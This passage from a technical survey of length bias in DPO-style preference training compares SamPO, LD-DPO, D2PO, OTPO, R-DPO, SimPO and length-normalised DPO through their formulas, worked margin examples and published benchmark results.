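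This explanation has some problems. The chosen responses contained reasons and averaged 61 words, so a gradient towards them should not favour two-word answers. The researchers also attribute plain DPO's shorter outputs to its strong push against long rejected responses. If that push shortens answers, weakening it should have made SamPO's answers longer than plain DPO's. KTO, which learns from individual responses instead of pairs and does no token sampling, also produced two-word answers.

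A simpler explanation for the direction of the change is that the shorter response is labeled as chosen in at least 98% of pairs, and SamPO doesn't change that. SamPO may let the model learn this pattern for longer, because when the log-ratios are negative, counting fewer tokens of a long rejected response keeps the margin smaller and the pair active. This doesn't explain why the answers ended up so much shorter than the chosen responses, though the starting model already skipped its reasoning in most cases.

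A developer with data like this should therefore change the pairs as well as the loss, for example by adding some in which the longer response is better. They should also check the learning rate, because the researchers ran SamPO at only one. When the researchers doubled that rate for plain DPO, its answers averaged 223 words instead of 15 and its accuracy fell to 47.01%.

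## Down-weighting excess tokens with LD-DPO

SamPO equalizes the token counts by randomly dropping tokens from the longer response. LD-DPO keeps every token but gives less weight to the excess tokens, which are those in the longer response beyond the length of the shorter one. The weight depends only on a token's position, so the margin has no sampling noise. A single setting, α, controls how far the loss departs from plain DPO.

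### The modified log-likelihood

Liu and colleagues split the log-probability of the longer response at the shared length T_m and multiply the second part by α:

$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t=T_m+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The shorter response has no excess tokens, so its log-probability stays the same. The formula gives standard DPO when α = 1 and ignores the excess tokens when α = 0, which is equivalent to truncating the longer response to the length of the shorter one. For values in between, each excess token counts as a fraction of a token. If the responses have 200 and 100 tokens and α is 0.5, the longer one counts as 150 tokens.

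The same quantity equals α times the log-probability of the whole response plus (1 − α) times the log-probability of its first T_m tokens. The training code therefore needs only two sums per response.

Liu and colleagues call the part they remove the "verbosity preference" and the part they keep "other preferences". The formula doesn't distinguish between them, so with α = 0.5, an excess token loses half its weight whether it belongs to padding or to an important correction.

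Suppose that the reference model gets the same weights, so that α multiplies the log-ratios of the excess tokens. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and mean log-ratios of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, α = 0.5 gives

$$\Delta_{200/100} = 0.1\,(100 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 100 \times 0.02 - 100 \times 0.01) = 0.2$$

$$\Delta_{100/200} = 0.1\,(100 \times 0.02 - 100 \times 0.01 - 0.5 \times 100 \times 0.01) = 0.05$$

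| Mean log-ratio, chosen / rejected | Longer response | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.01 | Chosen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 / 0.01 | Rejected | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| −0.01 / −0.02 | Chosen | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| −0.01 / −0.02 | Rejected | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The effect of length on the margin shrinks in proportion to α, whatever the sign of the log-ratios. For the two pairs with 638 and 100 tokens, plain DPO gave the pair with the short chosen response about 14 times the weight of the other. Setting α = 0.5 reduces that ratio to about 3.5.

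*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which sign occurs in practice. It plots the DPO loss of 1,000 random pairs against the length gap. The loss was larger when the chosen response was longer, so those pairs had smaller margins. This fits the rows with negative log-ratios, in which plain DPO gives long chosen responses the larger gradient weight. It is the opposite of the overestimated rewards that Lu and colleagues describe. The pairs with long chosen responses could also have been harder to learn for other reasons.

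Like SamPO, LD-DPO does not correct biased labels. In the earlier count of token gradients, setting α to 0.5 reduces the net upward push on the 200-token responses from 1,200 to 900, and setting it to 0 reduces the push to 600, as SamPO does.

SamPO draws new token positions at each step, so over several passes it trains on most of a long response, whereas LD-DPO with α = 0 never trains on the end of a long response, including its end-of-sequence token. When the longer response is chosen, the loss therefore makes the model less likely to stop where the shorter response stopped but does not train the model to stop where the longer one ends. A positive α keeps some of the information about where the longer response ends.

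### Reweighting the reference model

The formula modifies π_θ, the model being trained. The DPO margin also contains the reference model's log-probabilities, but Liu and colleagues never write out the complete loss, so it is unclear whether the reference model gets the same weights. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists papers with settings for reproducing them, gives the formula only for π_θ. Hugging Face's trainer documentation describes `ld_alpha` as a weight on the log-probabilities of the "verbose" tokens and does not mention the reference model. Li and colleagues, who compare token-weighting methods, apply LD-DPO's weights to the log-ratios, which reweights both models.

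The choice makes a large difference. If the loss reweights only the trained model, the reference model's excess tokens keep their full weight, and the longer response's implicit reward gains an extra term:

$$\text{offset} = -\,\beta\,(1-\alpha) \sum_{t=T_m+1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so the offset is positive. It increases the margin when the chosen response is longer and decreases it when the rejected response is longer. The offset depends only on the reference model, so it stays constant throughout training.

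If the excess tokens number 100 and have a mean log-probability of −1, the offset is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 when α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. R-DPO adds λ times the length gap to the margin, so it gives the same offset when λ = 0.05.

| | Both reweighted: Δ | σ(−Δ) | Trained model only: Δ | σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, chosen longer | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| First step, rejected longer | 0 | 0.50 | −5 | 0.993 |
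| Running example, chosen longer | 0.2 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| Running example, rejected longer | 0.05 | 0.49 | −4.95 | 0.993 |

When only the trained model is reweighted, the pair with the short chosen response starts with about 150 times the weight of the pair with the long one. Training then resembles training only on pairs whose chosen response is shorter, and doing that with plain DPO badly damaged Lu and colleagues' model. With 538 excess tokens, the offset would be 27, and the pair with the long chosen response would have almost no influence.

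The offset also differs from R-DPO's penalty, which is the same for every token. The offset is larger for excess text to which the reference model assigns low probability. This is unhelpful because it would be small for padding made of stock phrases, which are easy to predict.

A mean log-probability of −1 is only an illustration, and Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest a smaller offset. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, they measured the difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses with and without the excess tokens. Leaving those tokens out raised the difference by 18.4 on average when the chosen response was longer and lowered it by 13.7 when the rejected one was longer. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, these figures give margins of about +0.9 and −0.7 at the start of training, and weights of 0.29 and 0.66. That would still clearly push the model towards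 short responses, and the offset would be well above average for pairs with large length gaps.

The published answer lengths are weak evidence that Liu and colleagues reweighted only the trained model. In all six of their settings, LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were shorter than those of the model before preference training. Reweighting both models only weakens the influence of the excess tokens, which should slow the growth in length rather than reverse it. Reweighting only the trained model also adds an offset, which could make answers shorter than they were before training. R-DPO, which includes an offset by design, also produced answers shorter than the starting model's in five of the six settings.

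A developer can check whether a trainer reweights both models or only the trained model by looking at the implicit rewards before the first update. The trained model and the reference model are identical at that point, so every implicit reward should be zero if both get the same weights. If only the trained model is reweighted, the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses will both be positive. The average margin is a less reliable sign, because positive and negative offsets can cancel. Hugging Face's trainer logs the two averages as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, and its `eval_on_start` option computes them on held-out pairs before training begins.

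Reweighting both models is easier to control, because α then sets only the influence of the excess tokens. In the other version, α and β also set a length penalty, so changing β also changes the penalty.

### Results against plain DPO

Liu and colleagues tested Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, three model families from 2023 and 2024. In each family, they started from both the developer's chat model and a base model they had first trained on conversations. They trained each model for one pass over about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.1. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers.

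| Starting model | LC win rate, plain DPO | LC win rate, LD-DPO | Tokens before | Tokens, plain DPO | Tokens, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B base | 6.70% | 10.37% | 220 | 266 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B chat | 25.52% | 28.20% | 452 | 487 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B base | 12.58% | 16.82% | 167 | 235 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B instruct | 40.21% | 44.00% | 326 | 393 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B base | 10.20% | 12.14% | 173 | 204 | 155 |
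| Qwen2-7B instruct | 35.63% | 40.88% | 373 | 437 | 356 |

LD-DPO's answers were shorter than plain DPO's in every row. The paper reports reductions of 7.8% to 37.9%, though its token counts for the Llama3 base model give 38.7%. The LC win rate rose by 1.9 to 5.3 points.

LD-DPO's consistent gains across six settings are better evidence than any single gain. The comparison is still biased towards LD-DPO, because choosing the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. The team tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 and identified the best one for each model from its results, while plain DPO had one setting.

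The paper also reports no raw win rates for AlpacaEval, although the LC correction can give short answers too much credit. It does report raw win rates on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which partly make up for the omission.

| Arena-Hard | Raw win rate, plain DPO | Raw win rate, LD-DPO | Tokens, plain DPO | Tokens, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B chat | 10.2% | 10.1% | 661 | 603 |
| Llama3-8B instruct | 27.6% | 28.0% | 560 | 485 |
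| Qwen2-7B instruct | 23.4% | 31.2% | 576 | 516 |

With LD-DPO, the two Llama models did about as well as with plain DPO while writing 9% and 13% fewer tokens. Only Qwen2 did better than with plain DPO by clearly more than chance would explain.

Gains on other tests were small. MT-Bench scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose by 0.07 to 0.24 points. The average over eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose by less than a point in each setting.

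For example, when asked what language people speak in Argentina, the plain DPO model wrote 209 tokens, including a numbered list of minority languages and a closing summary. The LD-DPO model used 72 tokens to name Spanish and remark on the Argentine dialect, leaving out the list and the summary. A user who wanted to know about Quechua or Guarani would have preferred the longer answer.

### Choosing α

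Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers became much shorter as α fell from 1 to 0.5, but only a little shorter from 0.5 to 0. The LC win rate and the MT-Bench score both peaked at 0.5. They suggest that the verbosity preference is gone at 0.5 and that lower values remove useful information. The margin formula doesn't explain a turning point there, since the effect of length on the margin shrinks steadily until α reaches 0.

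The best α was 0.3 for the Llama2 chat model, 0.5 for the Llama3 instruct model and 0.6 for the Qwen2 instruct model. For the corresponding base models, it was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower. A value of 0.5 is a sensible first try because it lies in the middle of the range. Hugging Face presents it as the paper's suggested default, although it was the best value for only one of the three instruct models.

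Liu and colleagues define a model's "length sensitivity coefficient" as 1 − α at its best α. They propose that more capable models have lower coefficients because these models learn real preferences from the text and are less influenced by its length.

| Model | Best α | Coefficient | MT-Bench before training | LC win rate before training | Growth in length under plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
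| Llama2-13B chat | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.35 | 23.46% | 8% |
| Llama3-8B instruct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.36 | 38.28% | 21% |
| Qwen2-7B instruct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.95 | 34.09% | 17% |

The evidence for this is weak. How the three models rank in capability depends on the benchmark, since Qwen2 scores higher than Llama3 on MT-Bench but lower on AlpacaEval. The coefficient also doesn't predict how much responses lengthen, since they lengthened least for the supposedly most sensitive model. The models differ in size, tokenizer and training data too, any of which could affect the best α.

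As further evidence, the team reports how much the log-probability difference changes without the excess tokens. The average changes were 19.7 and 14.0 for Llama2, and 18.4 and 13.7 for Llama3. Llama2's changes are only 7% and 2% larger, and they measure how improbable the excess text is under each model, not how much that text misleads the model.

A developer should therefore choose α by experiment. Runs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 cover the range of the published optima, and a run at 1 serves as a control. The final comparison with other methods should not reuse the prompts used to choose α. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout and recommend trying α at other values of β, which matters most if the trainer reweights only the trained model.

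### Down-weighting only one side

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues applied the weights only to chosen responses or only to rejected ones. The sum of the two effects on length was almost exactly the effect of weighting both.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, α applied to | LC win rate | Tokens saved, AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard win rate | Tokens saved, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain DPO) | 40.21% | – | 27.6% | – |
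| Chosen only | 43.39% | 41 | 27.2% | 34 |
| Rejected only | 42.23% | 42 | 27.9% | 37 |
| Both | 44.00% | 85 | 28.0% | 75 |

It makes sense that the effects add up, because only one response in each pair has excess tokens, so the two versions change different pairs. The win rates are too close to rank the versions. A developer who wants shorter answers has no reason to down-weight excess tokens on only one side.

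### Whether later tokens matter less

LD-DPO assumes that a response's later tokens carry less information about why someone preferred it. Two lines of research from 2025 support this, one by cutting off the ends of responses and the other by gradually reducing token weights.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the first part of each response. In their DPO experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preference dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K and had GPT-4o judge its answers on AlpacaEval.

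| Share of each response kept | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.45% | 22.37% |
| 100% | 24.90% | 23.92% |
| 50% | 25.19% | 24.15% |
| 40% | 24.85% | 23.57% |
| 33% | 23.51% | 23.43% |
| 25% | 21.13% | 20.96% |

Training on half of each response matched training on the full responses, while training on a quarter gave no improvement over the starting model. But full-length training gained only 3.5 points, so the test could not have detected a modest loss from truncation.

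Reward models gave similar results. Keeping half of each response left accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, at 75.9% for one dataset, lowered it from 73.9% to 73.3% for a second and raised it from 66.0% to 72.2% for a third. Accuracy in some categories changed more than the total. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 73% and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 78%.

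These experiments do not test LD-DPO directly. Keeping half of each response reduces lengths of 200 and 100 tokens to 100 and 50, so the longer response is still twice as long. LD-DPO with α = 0 would keep 100 tokens of the longer response and all 100 of the shorter one.

Qi and colleagues are wary of their own result. They call training on truncated data "shallow alignment" and warn that it may improve scores while moving the model further from what people want. If annotators and AI judges react mostly to how an answer opens, truncation would keep most of what influences the label but remove content that users need.

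The other approach is D2PO, the method that Shao and colleagues propose. It multiplies the log-ratio at position t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, and does so in both responses:

$$\Delta_{\text{D2PO}} = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_c-1} \gamma^t\, \ell_t^{\,c} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_r-1} \gamma^t\, \ell_t^{\,r}$$

Here the count starts at 0, so the first token has full weight. At γ = 0.98, the team's best value, token 101 has a weight of 0.13 and token 201 a weight of 0.02. The weights add up to 43 in a 100-token response and 49 in a 200-token response, and the total can't exceed 50 for a response of any length. In the running example, the margins are 0.055 when the chosen response is longer and 0.038 when it is shorter. Unlike LD-DPO, D2PO ignores the length of the other response, so a token has the same weight in every pair.

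Shao and colleagues chose this scheme after comparing three instruct models with their DPO-trained versions. The two versions' next-token predictions differed most at the start of a response. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in another model. The pattern shows where DPO changed the models, but the reasons for the preferences may lie elsewhere in the responses. Once an answer has begun, both versions can predict the rest more easily.

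When trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, D2PO raised the LC win rates of Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-NeMo-12B by 2.2 to 5.1 points over plain DPO, and their raw win rates by 6.1 to 6.9 points. The larger gain in the raw rate suggests that D2PO's answers were not shorter than plain DPO's in this setup. With training on new pairs generated by each model itself, the LC gains were 5.9 to 8.8 points. In a blind comparison of 200 Gemma2 answers per benchmark, four human evaluators preferred D2PO to plain DPO in 67% of cases on AlpacaEval and 69% on Arena-Hard, counting ties as half.

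The team also compared ways of reducing the weights. The results match those for Gemma2 trained on its own responses.

| Weights | LC win rate | Raw win rate | AlpacaEval length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay (D2PO) | 59.7% | 57.2% | 1,950 | 66.4% |
| Power-law decay | 57.7% | 56.8% | 2,011 | 71.2% |
| Linear decay to zero | 54.5% | 48.3% | 1,713 | 59.4% |
| Full weight, then a hard cut-off | 54.7% | 48.6% | 1,762 | 57.4% |
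| Plain DPO | 53.4% | 47.0% | – | 56.7% |

The two schemes that dropped the end of the response gave shorter answers but much lower win rates than the two that kept some weight on every token. Liu and colleagues also found that α = 0 performed worse than α = 0.5. The experiments support reducing the weight of late tokens rather than removing them.

When Shao and colleagues set γ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight, results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard fell below plain DPO's. They take this as proof that early tokens are crucial. But at γ = 1.01, token 501 has 145 times the weight of the first token, so the margins of long responses can become very large. The poor results could come from the size of the weights as well as their order. A fairer test would reverse the order of D2PO's weights within each response, which would keep their total the same.

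### Weighting tokens by similarity

Li and colleagues raise the same objection to LD-DPO as to SamPO, that it cannot identify which tokens matter. Position and token count do not indicate whether a phrase answers the question.

Their alternative, OTPO, compares the two responses' tokens. It represents each token by the vector that the model computes for it in its last layer and measures the distance M_ij between token i of the chosen response and token j of the rejected one. It then looks for a table of weights Γ_ij that pairs up tokens at low cost:

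$$\Gamma^* = \arg\min_\Gamma \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\,\Omega(\Gamma) + \epsilon_2\big[\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\big]$$

This is an optimal transport problem, a type of problem first studied to find the cheapest way to move goods between places. The term Ω controls how widely the plan spreads the weight. A token's weight is the sum of its entries in Γ, so tokens with close counterparts in the other response get more weight. The KL terms keep each token's weight close to 1, its value in plain DPO. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the shared length. SamPO and LD-DPO with α = 0 give each response the same total but distribute it differently among the tokens.

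Li and colleagues illustrate the weights with a question about the capital of France. The chosen response has 20 tokens. The rejected one has 29 and ends with the names of three French writers. LD-DPO with α = 0.5 gives full weight to the first 20 tokens of the rejected response, including "I guess", and half weight to the last nine, which name Zola and Baudelaire. OTPO gives "Paris" the highest weight in the rejected response, 1.13, and gives most of the writers' names weights between 0.55 and 0.8.

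The example also shows that similarity is a poor measure of importance. The comma after "Paris" gets a weight of 1.08, almost as much as the name, and the highest weight in the chosen response, 1.48, goes to the opening word "The". Li and colleagues argue that content shared by both responses is likely to be relevant to the question, but when one response is right and the other wrong, the deciding words are often those that differ. If two solutions are identical except for the last number, similarity can at best identify where the answer is, and it can't determine which answer is better.

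OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 10.9% over plain DPO. This result supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that OTPO identifies the important tokens, because equalizing the totals could account for part of the gain. The objection to LD-DPO doesn't depend on how well OTPO works.

### When the decisive content comes last

Many responses put their most important content at the end. A mathematical solution states its result after the working, a program may fail only in its last function, and medical advice may end with the warning that makes it safe. If such a response is much longer than the other response in its pair, this content falls among the excess tokens.

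One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows the problem, although they present it as a success for LD-DPO. The prompt gives two facts, that Anne is cold and that cold people are furry, and asks whether Anne is furry. The LD-DPO model answers correctly in 43 tokens. The plain DPO model's 231-token answer immediately concludes that Anne is furry, goes through six more statements and ends with the conclusion that it is impossible to tell.

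If a developer used these two answers as a preference pair, with the short one chosen, the shared length would be 43 tokens. The first 43 tokens of the rejected answer contain the correct deduction and the start of a harmless remark about someone else, while the wrong conclusion is in the excess. With α = 0, training would lower the probability of the correct deduction and ignore the error. With α = 0.5, each token of the error would have half the weight of one of the first 43.

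The problem also arises when the chosen answer is the longer one. Suppose a 300-token solution reaches the right result in its last sentence, and the rejected response is a wrong answer of 120 tokens. The first 120 tokens of the solution get full weight, but the result gets only weight α. The loss still discourages the wrong answer in full, but it rewards the correct result less than the opening of the solution, which may only restate the problem.

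The published scores do not show that this harms reasoning. On GSM8K, LD-DPO scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.5 points higher than plain DPO across the six settings. On ProofWriter, the logic puzzle set that the example comes from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.7 with LD-DPO and 56.1 with plain DPO. Liu and colleagues argue that long answers give small models more chances to make mistakes. But UltraFeedback is mostly general conversation, so these scores do not show what would happen if most of the training pairs were long derivations.

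The value of the last part of a response evidently depends on the dataset. Qi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the first 40% of each Skywork response was 81% accurate on reasoning, compared with 70% for one trained on full responses. With UltraFeedback, the same truncation lowered accuracy on reasoning from 71% to 67%.

Before using LD-DPO on mathematics or code, a developer should read a few dozen pairs with large length gaps and mark the point in each better response where a reader can tell it is better. If that point often lies beyond the shared length, α should be close to 1 for those pairs. Hugging Face's `ld_alpha` is one value for the whole run, so a separate α for each domain needs custom code. The Olmo 3 team similarly exempted mathematics and coding pairs from its length cap.

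## How the data and token methods compare with penalties in the objective

R-DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO also try to keep length from driving the training, but they need only each response's total log-probability and length.

### Three changes to the objective

Park and colleagues derived R-DPO by subtracting a penalty of λ per token from the quantity that DPO is meant to maximize. For a response of T tokens, the best model under the new aim has

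$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda T\big]\Big)$$

Solving for the reward and following the same steps as in DPO leaves one extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \lambda\,(T_c - T_r)\big)$$

The length term lowers the weight of pairs whose chosen response is longer, even though it is positive for those pairs, because a larger total gives a pair a smaller weight in the update. The term already explains part of the annotator's choice, so the model learns less from these pairs and more from pairs whose chosen response is shorter. Park and colleagues compare the effect to a separate learning rate for each pair.

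The strength of the penalty depends on β as well as λ, because at the optimum each extra token multiplies the probability of a response by exp(−λ/β). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, 100 extra tokens make a response about 150 times less probable. With λ = 0.05, they make it about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable. Real training stops long before that optimum, but the same λ should still have a stronger effect when β is lower.

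Length-normalized DPO replaces each response's summed log-ratio with its average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \ell_t^{\,c} - \frac{\beta}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \ell_t^{\,r}\right)$$

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, also averages over tokens. It drops the reference model and subtracts a constant γ, the lead that the chosen response should have:

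$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_c}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_r}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Training without a reference model saves memory, but the loss no longer compares the model with its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why SimPO's results varied so much between models in their tests.

### A common form

All these losses equal −log σ(M) for some version of

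$$M = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} w_t^{\,c}\, \ell_t^{\,c} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} w_t^{\,r}\, \ell_t^{\,r} + b$$

where w is the weight on a token's log-ratio and b is an offset that does not change during training.

| Method | Token weight w | Offset b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 0 |
| SamPO | 1 or 0 at random, averaging T_m/T | 0 |
| LD-DPO | 1 up to the shared length, then α | 0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1/T | 0 |
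| R-DPO | 1 | λ(T_c − T_r) |
| SimPO | 1/T | β(ρ_c − ρ_r) − γ |

The LD-DPO row assumes that the trainer reweights both models. In the SimPO row, ρ is a response's mean token log-probability under the starting model. SimPO fits the form because the mean log-probability under the trained model equals the mean log-ratio plus ρ. SimPO is therefore length-normalized DPO with a fixed offset, although its code never computes the offset. If the chosen response has a higher ρ than the rejected one, the pair begins with a larger M and a smaller weight.

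At the first training step M equals b, so R-DPO favours pairs with short chosen responses from the start.

### R-DPO as a way of balancing the data

Reweighting the pairs multiplies a pair's whole loss, which the common form does not cover. Yet R-DPO has nearly the same effect. Take two pairs that both have a gap of g tokens, one with the longer response chosen and the other with the shorter one chosen. At the first step, R-DPO gives the shorter-chosen pair more weight by a factor of

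$$\frac{\sigma(\lambda g)}{\sigma(-\lambda g)} = e^{\lambda g}$$

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, 350 pairs had a length gap of 101 to 300 tokens. The longer response won 235 of these and the shorter one won 115. Reweighting within that band gives each shorter-chosen pair 235/115 = 2.04 times the weight of a longer-chosen pair. R-DPO produces the same ratio at a gap of 200 tokens if λ is 0.0036. The same calculation gives λ = 0.0040 for the band up to 100 tokens, with a typical gap of 50, and 0.0032 for the band over 300 tokens if the typical gap is 400.

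The two methods can also have the same optimum. Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators pick the longer one with probability p. R-DPO's loss is lowest when the longer response's implicit reward exceeds the shorter one's by log(p/(1−p)) − λg. If λg equals the log-odds, this difference is zero and the model learns no preference for either response. DPO on perfectly reweighted pairs also gives a difference of zero.

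R-DPO assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the length gap, while reweighting uses the counts in each band. R-DPO needs no bands, which helps when some bands would hold very few pairs. Both methods leave every token with a weight of 1, so the sum over tokens still affects the margins later in training.

A developer can therefore estimate λ before training by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the chosen response from the length gap alone, without a constant term, and using the coefficient as the estimate. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the longer responses were better.

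Published values of λ vary widely. Park and colleagues used 0.005 or 0.01 for most runs on the Anthropic dialogues, and values from 0.05 to 0.5 for the TL;DR summaries. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 on UltraFeedback, where the log-odds of the longer response winning are at most 0.24. At a gap of 100 tokens, λ = 0.05 adds 5 to M, about twenty times that maximum. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their R-DPO models with a far stronger push towards short responses than balancing the labels required.

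### Margins on the running example

The table gives M for the running example, where the responses have 200 and 100 tokens. It covers two cases, one with mean log-ratios of 0.02 and 0.01 and the other with −0.01 and −0.02. Length-normalized DPO uses β = 5. For SimPO, β = 2 and γ = 1, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, and the starting model's mean log-probability is −1 for both responses. The other methods use β = 0.1.

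| Method | Positive log-ratios, longer chosen | Positive, shorter chosen | Negative, longer chosen | Negative, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| SamPO (expected) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R-DPO, λ = 0.005 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| SimPO | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

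SamPO and length-normalized DPO make M independent of which response is longer. R-DPO is designed to increase the difference between pairs where the chosen response is shorter and pairs where it is longer. With positive log-ratios, it gives the first pair a weight of 0.62 and the second 0.31. This is useful for offsetting labels that favour long responses, but if the labels are already balanced, it creates a bias towards short responses.

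SimPO's values are equal here only because the starting model gives both texts the same mean log-probability. Later tokens in a response are often easier to predict, which raises the mean for long responses. If the longer response had a mean log-probability of −0.9, M would be −0.78 when it is chosen and −1.18 when it is rejected. SimPO would then give somewhat more weight to the pair whose chosen response is shorter.

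### R-DPO against a higher β

Raising β also keeps a DPO model's answers short, so a length penalty is useful only if it works better than raising β. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with several values of β and λ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the datasets' chosen responses. At the same β, R-DPO's answers were much shorter than plain DPO's. Its win rate was slightly higher on the dialogues and slightly lower on the summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant.

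R-DPO models trained at lower β wrote answers about as long as plain DPO's at β = 0.5. At that length, R-DPO's win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. The penalty let the models move further from the starting model without writing longer answers.

In Park and colleagues' two-pass run on the dialogues at β = 0.1, R-DPO's win rate rose throughout training, while plain DPO's peaked early. The final R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the final plain DPO model, with almost half the answer length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO first learns to write at length, which raises its win rate, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The paper gives λ as 0.1 for this run, ten times the largest value in its other dialogue experiments, so the number may be a misprint.

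### The comparison by LD-DPO's developers

Liu and colleagues tested R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO alongside LD-DPO. These are the results for the Llama3-8B instruct and base models, with LC win rates and response lengths from AlpacaEval.

| Method | Instruct, LC | Tokens | Base, LC | Tokens | Instruct, Arena-Hard win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 38.28% | 326 | 8.40% | 167 | 24.3% | 470 |
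| Plain DPO | 40.21% | 393 | 12.58% | 235 | 27.6% | 560 |
| R-DPO | 41.07% | 318 | 12.15% | 155 | 27.1% | 455 |
| SimPO | 39.14% | 374 | 9.96% | 194 | 23.9% | 495 |
| SamPO | 40.77% | 368 | 14.62% | 200 | 28.2% | 533 |
| LD-DPO | 44.00% | 308 | 16.82% | 144 | 28.0% | 485 |

LD-DPO had the highest LC win rate in all six settings tested and the shortest AlpacaEval answers in five. On the Llama2 base model, R-DPO's answers were shorter, averaging 198 tokens to LD-DPO's 208. LD-DPO's smallest lead in LC win rate was on the Qwen2 base model, where it scored 12.14% and SimPO scored 12.08%.

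Arena-Hard win rates are not corrected for length, and LD-DPO does not always have the highest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SamPO scored 0.2 points higher than LD-DPO with answers 10% longer. WPO, which weights each preference pair to imitate training on the model's own answers, had the highest win rate, 28.8% at 553 tokens. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 28% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between R-DPO, SamPO, LD-DPO and plain DPO are too small to rank them. Their answer lengths do differ clearly. R-DPO's answers were 105 tokens shorter than plain DPO's, and its win rate was half a point lower.

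On the Llama2 chat model, all the win rates were close to 10%, and plain DPO had the highest. The methods differed clearly only on the Qwen2 instruct model, where LD-DPO won 31.2% with answers of 516 tokens and R-DPO won 29.1% with answers of 538. SimPO, SamPO and plain DPO won between 23.4% and 26.0% with answers of at least 576 tokens.

R-DPO did better with the instruct models than with the base models. It beat plain DPO's LC win rate on all three instruct models, by 0.8 to 3.2 points, but fell below it on two of the three base models. On MT-Bench, all three base models scored lower with R-DPO than with plain DPO, and two scored lower than before preference training. The base models already wrote short answers, so a λ as strong as 0.05 may have cut useful content.

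In Liu and colleagues' six settings, SamPO prevented between 9% and 59% of the growth in length, with an average of 38%, compared with a quarter to a third in the earlier tests.

### The comparison by SamPO's developers

Lu and colleagues also compared SamPO with R-DPO and SimPO. Their tables call R-DPO "Length-normed DPO", although it does not divide by length.

| Method | Tulu2-13B, LC | Raw | Tokens | Llama-3-8B, LC | Raw | Tokens |
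|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 15.02% | 10.66% | 372 | 23.20% | 23.34% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.40% | 7.47% | 250 | 27.44% | 24.04% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.84% | 5.21% | 336 | 31.29% | 26.82% | 375 |
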